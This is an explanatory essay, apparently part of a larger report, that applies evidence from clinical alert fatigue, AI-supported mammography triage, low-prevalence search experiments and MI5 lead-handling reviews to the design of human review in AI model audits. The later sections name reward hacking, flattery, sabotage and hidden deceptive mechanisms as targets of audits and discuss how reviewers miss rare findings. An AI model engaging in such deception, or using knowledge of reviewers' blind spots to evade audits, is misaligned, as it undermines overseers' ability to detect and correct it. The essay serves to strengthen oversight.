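Two hospitals could each produce 1,000 alerts, 50 of them important, and clinicians at both could override 95%. Clinicians at one hospital might accept exactly the 50 important alerts, while those at the other might accept 50 at random and catch 2.5 important ones on average. Because the override rate is the same, distinguishing the two hospitals requires examining individual cases.

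In two of the studies that van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 36.5% and 39% of alerts to be false. In one of these, the experts also agreed with 95.6% of clinicians' overrides of valid alerts. In three studies, patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Reviewers in two of those three assessed whether the events were preventable, and found preventable ones after 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

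Other reviews are less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the share may differ among their colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 10% of them inappropriately, and that the inappropriate dismissals led to roughly 196,600 adverse events.

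A clinician can also make the right choice for the wrong reason. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) asked 18 trainee doctors to enter prescriptions for six fictional patients under time pressure in a noisy room, without telling them that the study was about alerts, and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They responded incorrectly or gave an incorrect explanation for 30% of alerts. Some planned to measure the drug's level in the patient's blood, when the danger was an abnormal heart rhythm that only a heart trace would show. A menu entry such as "patient will be monitored" would have hidden this mistake.

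Van der Sijs then checked what happened to patients at a Rotterdam hospital after doctors overrode alerts about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm. These combinations call for a heart trace to make the override safe, but only 33% of 168 patients had one within a month. Among the 49 patients with traces from before and after the override, 31% had developed a change that put them at risk of a dangerous rhythm.

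### What happened when hospitals changed the alerts

Hospitals have tried to make important alerts stand out by sorting them into tiers. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the centre that displayed them differently according to severity, and 10% at the centre that did not.

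Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other site. The 100% rate isn't evidence of attention, because a hard stop at the tiered site prevented clinicians from ordering the drug combination at all. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, since clinicians at both sites could override them. They accepted 29% of these at the tiered site and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the comparison, suggests that the tiered site had less alert fatigue because fewer of its alerts interrupted people. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers recorded how clinicians responded to alerts but did not measure harm to patients.

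Adding a severity rating to the text of an alert appears to do less. When van der Sijs tried this in Rotterdam, most of the doctors she asked found the information helpful, but overrides increased. Some of these overrides may have been sensible decisions to continue the drug and monitor the patient. The tiered site in Paterno and colleagues' study had also changed how clinicians had to respond to an alert.

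Another approach is to remove alerts. In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and overall acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The table covers orders that triggered a single alert, where it is clear which alert the clinician was responding to.

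| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Clinicians did not accept more of the other alerts after the removal, which suggests that it did not free up attention. The acceptance rate for drug interaction alerts did rise, but this could have happened without greater attention. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. If they had also accepted about 175 severe alerts before the change, the other 223 acceptances would have come from nearly 15,000 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing those alerts would then raise the overall rate even if clinicians responded to severe alerts as before. The change still saved clinicians many interruptions. The study recorded only clinicians' responses to alerts, so it could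 not show whether the change harmed any patients.

Removing alerts can be dangerous if the rule for choosing them is poor. After doctors complained about the heart-rhythm alerts, the Dutch national drug database adopted narrower criteria. Van der Sijs applied these to the 49 patients with heart traces. They would have cut the alerts by 53% but identified only 47% of the patients at risk, about what deleting alerts at random would achieve. The criteria were based on the drugs and left out other risk factors such as age, sex and kidney function. The Rotterdam hospital did not introduce them.

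Staff opinion may not be a safe guide to which alerts to turn off. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts the hospital could turn off for everyone, and they did not agree unanimously on any alert. Alerts that clinicians overrode more often got more votes for removal, but the official seriousness rating made no difference.

A few alerts often cause much of the burden, so it is worth searching for them systematically. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One reminded doctors to verify a patient's medication list, and staff took no action on 299,523 of its 303,166 appearances. It fired whenever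 a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

Three of the 11 alerts had recently become much more frequent. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and it surged around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with its users suggested that the change in masking policy had caused the surge, which the override counts alone could not have revealed. The researchers tracked overrides and did not measure effects on patients.

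Software can also suppress alerts that the patient's record contradicts. Masud and colleagues studied 101,492 allergy alerts and found that only 9.7% involved the exact drug listed as an allergy, while the rest involved related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts, but they did not test this.

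The lower figure is safer because in the other 18% of cases, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy entry, and a reaction to that drug may have been the reason for the entry. Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug. Clinicians overrode alerts at nearly the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or not (98.8%). With rates this high, it is difficult to tell whether clinicians were using sound judgement or overriding alerts by reflex.

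Some problems have better solutions than an alert. Certain drugs block each other's absorption unless nurses give them a few hours apart. In the Rotterdam hospital's alerts about these drugs, doctors had to scroll to see the recommended interval, and the alerts could reappear even after a doctor had entered the correct times. On eight wards, van der Sijs and colleagues taught staff about the problem, gave them a table of the correct intervals and corrected individual mistakes. The share of combinations given incorrectly fell from 56.4% to 36.2%, and was still 38.9% two years later, when the table still hung in many medication rooms. A later attempt across 28 wards relied on discussions with senior staff and feedback from pharmacy technicians, and did not give the table to new wards. The error rate barely changed, from 46.7% to 45.2%. Unlike most studies of alerts, this research measured how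 patients received their drugs.

### Two sepsis systems with different results

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and delays in treatment can be fatal, so some hospitals use software that continuously scans patients' records and warns staff about likely cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that the medical records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

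The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis (12% precision). These were 33% of all sepsis stays. Clinicians had already recognised and treated many of these patients. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays for each patient the alert might have helped them treat sooner. An audit team could make the same calculation for an interpretability pipeline by dividing the number of flagged findings by the number of confirmed findings that its other tests had missed.

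TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no one did, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A companion study found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

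The TREWS study compared prompt responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may have responded faster to clearer cases or on quieter shifts, and the adjustment may not have removed such differences. The results for both systems are several years old, and Epic has since revised its model.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, switched on an alert in random order across wards in five Saudi hospitals, covering about 60,000 patients. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were a relative 15% or so lower with the alert. A simple alert can therefore help if staff act on it, but even a more complicated model may add little if it mostly flags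 patients whom doctors are already treating.

### What applies to audit reviewers

Clinicians receive alerts while they are trying to do something else. One interviewed clinician described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and not wanting to update the resuscitation instructions at that moment. Findings don't interrupt audit reviewers in this way, because reading them is the reviewers' job. Low acceptance rates in hospitals therefore can't predict how often an audit reviewer would miss a real finding. Ancker and colleagues associate each extra reminder with a 30% drop in acceptance, but a team should not use that figure to estimate how much d, the chance of recognising a real finding, would fall.

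Clinicians also know things the software doesn't. A doctor can dismiss an allergy alert in two seconds because the patient took the drug last week without trouble. An audit reviewer usually has little information beyond what the pipeline provides, so a two-second rejection is harder to justify. A team that records how long each first look takes could see whether reviewers speed up as the Singapore doctors did, but it would have to recheck some of their decisions to learn whether accuracy had fallen.

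Repetition is likely to be a problem in both settings. If a pipeline reports the same harmless formatting feature under 50 slightly different labels, reviewers may learn to reject anything that resembles it, including the one finding that matters. Grouping near-duplicates would reduce this risk and save time. As at the Mayo Clinic, counting rejections by feature, label type or pipeline step might show that a few sources produce most of the false leads, and fixing those sources would help more than asking reviewers to concentrate more.

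Other filters could have the same problem as the Dutch heart-rhythm rule. Before adopting a filter, a team can check whether it keeps a larger share of the findings that people have already confirmed than of all findings. If it keeps 47% of both, it is no better than picking findings at random, however much time it saves. This check covers only the kinds of problem that earlier reviews found, and serious mechanisms may be too rare to appear among them.

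Hospital records also show why reviewers should give a specific reason for each decision. "Patient will be monitored" is uninformative, as is "not concerning" in a review of an interpretability finding. A more useful reason would be "the feature was active only because the model was quoting a spy novel", which a colleague can check.

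## What happens when software decides how much human attention each case gets?

Breast screening is the best-tested example of software dividing up expert attention. Radiologists examine X-rays of apparently healthy women and find cancer in roughly 5 of every 1,000. Their job is to look for rare problems, so their work is closer to an audit reviewer's than that of doctors who receive drug alerts while doing something else.

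European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan. In Germany they read independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At the paper's assumed speed of 50 scans an hour, that is about 45 hours of reading for each additional cancer.

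### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used software to decide which scans needed a second reader. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this method or to ordinary double reading without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) added the results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, before the next round or within two years.

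| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with almost no increase in false alarms. Its interval cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that the new method was not unacceptably worse, but it does not establish that the method reduced interval cancers.

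MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Sending most scans to one reader explains the reduced reading workload but is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, which probably came from the marks and the visible risk scores. A review of other trials, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reports smaller gains from different arrangements. One trial found 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. In Korea, single readers found 13.8% more with AI support. The review calculates a pooled figure but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

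### Where the readers' time went

An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, shows how unevenly the cancers were distributed in the AI-supported group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Scans that scored 1 to 7 took up about two thirds of all readings and yielded 6 of the 244 cancers. A team that ranked scans by expected benefit per hour would read these last, and might never reach them if its hours were fixed. MASAI had enough radiologists to read every scan at least once, but an audit team facing 100,000 findings doesn't have enough reviewers to do the same.

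Those six cancers are also only the ones that a radiologist noticed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which analysed Norwegian scans, found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers would have been invisible at screening, so the software could not have flagged them all. Even so, a priority score that does well on findings reviewers have already confirmed may do much worse on the rest, because the confirmed findings are probably easier to recognise.

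MASAI's software also flagged about the riskiest 1% of scans in the worklist so that radiologists could read them promptly. In the interim analysis, the flagged scans contained 55.7% of the cancers found. The trial did not report how long women waited for results, but a hypothetical example shows how reordering affects waiting times. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, 10 of them urgent, and one radiologist reads 50 an hour. In random order, each scan waits 59 minutes on average. If software moves 30 scans to the front, including 8 of the urgent ones, those 30 wait 17 minutes on average and the other 70 wait 77 minutes.

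The two urgent scans that the software missed therefore wait 18 minutes longer, on average, than they would have without it. Someone in a hospital still reads them that day, but an audit's deadline may pass before anyone reviews a finding that the software missed.

### Why later diagnosis makes the evidence strong

A missed breast cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and Sweden records the diagnosis in a cancer registry. Researchers can use these records to count the misses in each group and re-examine the earlier scans. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening.

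Audits rarely have an equivalent of interval cancers. A hidden mechanism may never produce visible behaviour, or may do so only in circumstances nobody monitors, and the developer may replace the model before anything happens. Incidents after release reveal some misses, as they did when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. But an absence of incidents is much weaker evidence than an absence of interval cancers, because no registry records most of the cases.

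An audit team could still copy the randomisation by assigning findings at random to two review methods. Each group would then contain roughly the same number of real findings, so the method that confirmed more would probably have higher recall, even though nobody knew the total. This works only if the confirmations are correct and there are enough real findings. MASAI's interim analysis included 447 cancers, and its difference in detection still just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). An audit with 20 real findings could detect only a very large difference.

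The extra confirmed findings also have to matter. Screening can find growths that would never have harmed the patient, so Hernström and colleagues checked which kinds of cancer made up the increase. AI-supported reading found 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Of those, 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade. An audit team comparing two methods would need to check whether the extra findings from one were just harmless quirks.

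### People miss more when targets are rare

The risk score also changes what a radiologist expects to see. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 scan in 14 in MASAI's high-risk group, compared with 1 in 5,000 in the lowest-risk group. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. None reported noticing that a scan didn't belong. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans they saw contained cancer.

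In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The laboratory readers may have been more alert because they knew they were in a study, but Evans and colleagues think motivation was probably higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a far larger difference in a game in which players search luggage for banned items. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which students looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes.

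| Search | How often the target appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luggage game | Less than 0.15% | 73% |
| Luggage game | More than 1% | 8% |
| Radiologists in the clinic | About 1% | 30% |
| Radiologists in the laboratory | 50% | 12% |
| Students looking for letters | 10% for each letter | About 31% |

The rows come from different tasks, so the effect of rarity can be judged only by comparing rows within the luggage game or within the radiology study. In the game, how often each individual item appeared mattered. This suggests that audit reviewers who often see reward hacking could still be poor at noticing rare sabotage, even if problems overall are fairly common in the queue.

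The low-prevalence effect has replicated well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

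Demanding more evidence for rare events is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer asks how many times more likely the evidence would be if a finding were real than if it were false. To minimize the expected cost of mistakes, the reviewer should report the finding if:

evidence ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here b is the base rate. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the findings are real and 99 when 1% are. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at a 1% base rate drops to 1. A false alarm at the first look only leads to an unnecessary full review, while a miss could leave a dangerous mechanism in a released model. Reviewers therefore need instructions to pass doubtful findings on, because they will habitually tend to reject them.

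Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback constantly reminded them that most trials contained nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as examples of a category that has become rare. Audit reviewers seldom learn quickly whether they were right, so they could drift in either direction. A team could detect such drift by having reviewers re-judge some findings at the end of the audit.

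Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including delaying when people can respond and showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. One method did work: asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of asking whether a target was present. But the effect returned when a later study asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Reviewers could similarly be required to pick the most worrying finding in each batch, but their later decision on whether to confirm it would still be vulnerable to the effect.

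### Planted cases

Airport security uses threat image projection, which can both measure and improve screeners' attention. It adds a fake image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. An audit team could similarly add planted cases (items with known answers) to the reviewers' queue.

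Planted cases also make targets seem more common. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students each did 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among these searches, which raised the overall rate to 25%. The other 52 did a single run of 50 extra searches, half of which contained a target, which raised the overall rate to about 17%. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the additions. In another experiment, frequently planted targets improved detection even when students got no feedback on the planted trials, so their expectations seem to explain much of the improvement.

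The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. In an experiment with two possible targets, one letter made up 80% of the planted cases and the other 20%. The students' success rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. When every planted case was of one letter, students did not improve at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter.

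This is a serious limitation for an audit. Planted examples of flattery and reward hacking could train reviewers to look for those two problems without helping them notice an unfamiliar kind of deception. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it, but nobody has established this. The letters they used were also much simpler than a transcript or a circuit.

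Planted cases can also increase false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people detected more cancers with planted cases but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling cancers from normal scans. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments that tried seven remedies. The only one that helped people find rare targets was short runs in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, but these runs also caused more false alarms. A study of airport screeners, reported in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, found that the improvement continued after such a run ended. A short practice session at the start of each day might therefore provide some of the benefit of planting cases throughout the queue.

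Planted cases also take reviewers' time. In the earlier example, a team with 160 hours spent 15 minutes on a first look at each of 200 findings, 20 of them real. Adding 40 planted cases would take 10 hours and raise the apparent base rate from 10% to 25%. If this raised the share of real findings that reviewers pass from 70% to 80%, the team would catch about 15.4 of them instead of 14. If reviewers were already passing 90%, even a perfect first look would not make up for the lost hours. These figures assume that false alarms stay the same, which the breast-screening experiment makes doubtful.

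Fewer planted cases are enough for a rough check on attention. If reviewers recognise 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The test measures how well reviewers recognise findings like the planted ones, and it is fair only if the planted cases look like the pipeline's ordinary output. Someone also has to keep them out of the audit's results. Evans and colleagues blocked their inserted scans from official reports and told a radiologist about one only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal result for it. Testing the pipeline itself is a separate task, which can be done with models that have implanted behaviours.

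### Whether readers trust the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of checking for oneself. MASAI provides some indirect evidence about it. The researchers told radiologists to call back every woman whose scan was in the top 1% of risk, unless it was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women, so they were not accepting every warning.

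Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate had not risen. But that rate only reflects whether readers trusted high scores too much. Readers who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers instead. The interval cancer rate did not rise, which is reassuring, although gains among high-risk scans could have masked losses among low-risk ones. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software, particularly if studies keep showing that it is safe.

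MASAI did not directly test how wrong scores affect readers by deliberately showing them such scores and comparing their accuracy with and without them. The trial also provides little evidence about inexperienced readers. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, and those with less than two years could not read scans alone. Twelve read at least 5,000 scans a year. Audit reviewers are unlikely to have had that much practice, so they may find it harder to recognise when the software is wrong.

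### What to show a reviewer, and when

In MASAI, radiologists saw the software's risk score from the start, but its marks on the scan stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. The trial had no group that saw the marks immediately, so it can't show how much the delay helped. The strongest evidence for hiding a conclusion therefore remains Arslan's experiments, which involved AI checkers rather than people.

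Hiding the automated label until a human reviewer has written a description still takes little effort, and a pipeline could do the same for an AI checker. The team should save both the original description and any later revision, so it can check whether reviewers often abandon correct descriptions after seeing wrong labels. Second opinions can be swayed in the same way. In the part of Sweden where MASAI took place, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's assessment, so the two readings are not independent. Audit reviewers could work separately and compare their answers afterwards.

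The case for hiding a priority score is less clear. MASAI deliberately showed radiologists the score, in the hope that they would be more cautious about calling women back when cancer was unlikely and more willing when it was likely. This makes sense when the score is accurate, and earlier studies had measured how many cancers received each score. An audit team can usually only guess how many real findings a high or low score represents.

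A bad score can put findings in the wrong order and also make reviewers more likely to miss a real finding when they read it. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of real findings in a mixed queue, and labelling findings as high or low priority changes this to 12% in the high group and 40% in the low group. The 30% and 12% figures are from Evans and colleagues, and the 40% is invented. The labels then reduce missed findings overall only if more than about 36% of the real findings are in the high group. Even then, a reviewer who reads a serious finding with a low score has a 60% chance of recognising it, down from 70% without the labels.

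A team can use the score to choose which findings to review without showing the score to reviewers. It can also mix high- and low-scoring findings in each batch so that the order does not reveal the score. Once the team has enough confirmed results to say how often high-scoring findings are real (1 in 14, for example), it could show the score to some reviewers, hide it from others, and compare what they find.

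## What does intelligence analysis show about choosing leads and weighing evidence?

Intelligence agencies, like audit teams, receive more leads than they can investigate, and they seldom have enough confirmed cases to know how often a high-priority lead is real. Official reviews of terrorist attacks describe how investigators chose which leads to follow and what went wrong. Psychologists have tested in experiments how well analysts weigh incomplete evidence for competing explanations.

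### How MI5 ranks its leads

In October 2017, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, said that it was running well over 500 live operations involving about 3,000 people, and that it had looked at more than 20,000 others in the past. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017) reports these figures. In it, David Anderson, a barrister who had previously reviewed the UK's terrorism laws, assessed the internal reviews that MI5 and the police carried out after four attacks that year. MI5 calls people under investigation active subjects of interest, and people it has stopped investigating closed subjects.

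When new intelligence doesn't belong to an existing investigation, staff assess how serious the threat is, how credible the information is, whether anyone can act on it and whether an investigation would be proportionate. Seriousness, credibility and the ability to act correspond roughly to h, p and d in the score for ranking findings. Each investigation then gets one of four priorities:

1. There is credible intelligence that someone is planning an attack.
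2. There is other extremist activity, such as terrorist training or fundraising.
3. There is uncorroborated intelligence, and MI5 needs to find out whether it points to a threat.
4. Someone who was a serious threat in the past may become one again.

Priority 3 could be useful in an audit because it puts uncertain leads in a separate category, with the aim of learning more about them. A simple score might leave them at the bottom of the list.

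Investigating a correctly ranked lead can still fail to reveal a plot. Khuram Butt, one of three men who killed eight people around London Bridge in June 2017, had been the main subject of an MI5 investigation for almost two years. MI5 suspended the investigation twice to move staff to more urgent work. It reopened the case a month before the attack but still did not discover the plan. In terms of the score, p and h were high enough to justify the investigation, but d was low because Butt carefully hid what he was doing.

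### The Manchester case

On 22 May 2017, Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at the end of a concert in Manchester. MI5 had first investigated him in 2014, because it thought he might be an unidentified person who had acted suspiciously with someone it was already investigating. He was not that person, and MI5 closed his case that July, rating the remaining risk as low. In October 2015, it reopened the case and closed it again on the same day, after realising that his supposed contact with an Islamic State figure in Libya was indirect.

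Twice in the months before the attack, MI5 received intelligence about Abedi that later proved highly relevant to his plan. According to Anderson, staff thought at the time that the intelligence concerned either something innocent or a crime unrelated to terrorism.

MI5 also had an automated process that searched its data for closed subjects who might be becoming active again. By 3 March 2017, it had picked out Abedi, whom Anderson describes as one of a small number selected from more than 20,000. Staff scheduled a discussion of these cases for 31 May, 89 days after MI5 recorded the flag and nine days after the bombing.

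According to Anderson's report, MI5 misread the intelligence and was too slow to follow up the automated flag. Misreading calls for more context or a second opinion, and delay calls for a faster handover. But a public inquiry later concluded that the officers had understood more than the report suggested, and that the most serious delay was elsewhere.

John Saunders, a former High Court judge, chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry. He had evidence from the officers who handled the intelligence, whom Anderson had not interviewed (Saunders, 2023, *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*).

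| Event | Anderson, 2017 | Saunders, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First piece of intelligence | Staff did not see a link to terrorism | An officer suspected a possible link but passed on too little context |
| Second piece of intelligence | Staff did not see a link to terrorism | Three officers saw a possible link, but the first of them reported it too late |
| Automated flag | The meeting came after the attack | The late meeting was not a missed opportunity |

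If the report on the first piece of intelligence had contained more context, colleagues would probably have made some low-level enquiries, but Saunders thinks these were unlikely to uncover the plot. The second piece mattered more. The officer who assessed it thought it might be urgent, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write the report on the same day. Colleagues acted promptly once they received the report, which Saunders takes as strong evidence that the officer should have sent it sooner. By then, MI5 had missed the chance to take an investigative step that could have produced useful intelligence. Saunders does not identify the step in the public version of his own report.

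The officer closest to the evidence therefore had a reasonable suspicion both times, but did not pass it on fully or quickly enough. An audit has a similar handover between the first look and the full review. If the first reviewer marks a transcript only as "possibly relevant", the next reviewer has to rediscover the reason for concern. The first reviewer could instead write down the most serious plausible explanation, the evidence for it and how soon someone needs to review the transcript.

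The delayed meeting probably made little difference because the automated search used information that investigators had already considered. Saunders found no reason to believe an earlier meeting would have prevented the attack, but he encouraged MI5 to invest in the tool because it had correctly picked out Abedi. An audit team can avoid such a delay more easily than MI5 can, since it usually knows its deadline. If the team discusses flagged findings every 90 days, a new flag will wait 45 days on average. Meeting weekly would reduce the average wait to three and a half days.

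### Could an investigation have stopped the attack?

MI5's internal review concluded that reopening the investigation in early 2017 would probably not have stopped the attack. Anderson declined to endorse this, and stressed how uncertain any such judgement is. Saunders found a "realistic possibility" that MI5 could have obtained intelligence that might have prevented the attack, for example by following Abedi from the airport on 18 May to the car where he kept the explosive. But he could not say that prevention was more likely than not.

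These conclusions are compatible because prevention depended on several uncertain steps. To use invented numbers, suppose the missed step had a 40% chance of producing useful intelligence, that intelligence had a 60% chance of leading officers to follow Abedi, and following him had a 50% chance of leading them to the explosive. The overall chance of success would be 12% (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5), which is low but well worth having when 22 lives are at stake. The public evidence is not detailed enough to estimate the real percentages.

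More staff might not have helped directly. One officer said the regional team was "struggling to cope" in 2017 and found it hard to make time for new leads and intelligence about closed subjects. But Saunders accepted MI5's evidence that a lack of resources had not caused any of the mistakes about Abedi. Likewise, before assuming it needs more review hours, an audit team that misses a serious finding should check whether anyone had seen it.

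Finding this out may require talking to the original reviewers. Saunders found that MI5's official position was sometimes a justification constructed afterwards that did not reflect what its officers had thought at the time. The inquiry also had more time than the internal reviews and obtained documents they had not found. An audit team could preserve similar evidence by saving each reviewer's first notes, including doubts left out of the final report.

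### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* is a classic explanation of why warnings fail. It distinguishes signals, which are clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, which is the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, American officials had many signals, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, but they also had a lot of information that pointed to other targets or to no attack at all. The signals became easy to recognise only after the attack, when everyone knew which danger had been real.

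Noise in this sense includes good intelligence about other threats. In the years before 2017, MI5 concentrated on people travelling to and from Syria, and Saunders found that this led both MI5 and the police to underestimate the risk from Libya. MI5 investigated people returning from Libya only if they met certain criteria. One senior officer said it was a relief to have a clear policy that was easier to follow. Saunders agreed that MI5 needed a threshold, but thought it was set too high and was not nuanced enough.

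A busy audit team could easily adopt a similar rule, such as reviewing only features whose labels mention deception or sabotage. To keep the rule from becoming outdated, the team could regularly check a few findings that narrowly fail it.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a mistake was avoidable. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about historical events and estimated how likely different outcomes had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

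People who review a failure also have an easier task than the original investigators. MI5's 2017 reviews used the equivalent of 35 full-time staff for 16 weeks, and the reviewers could search for the attackers by name. Before the attacks, Abedi was one of more than 20,000 closed subjects. One person would need about 11 years to spend an hour on each.

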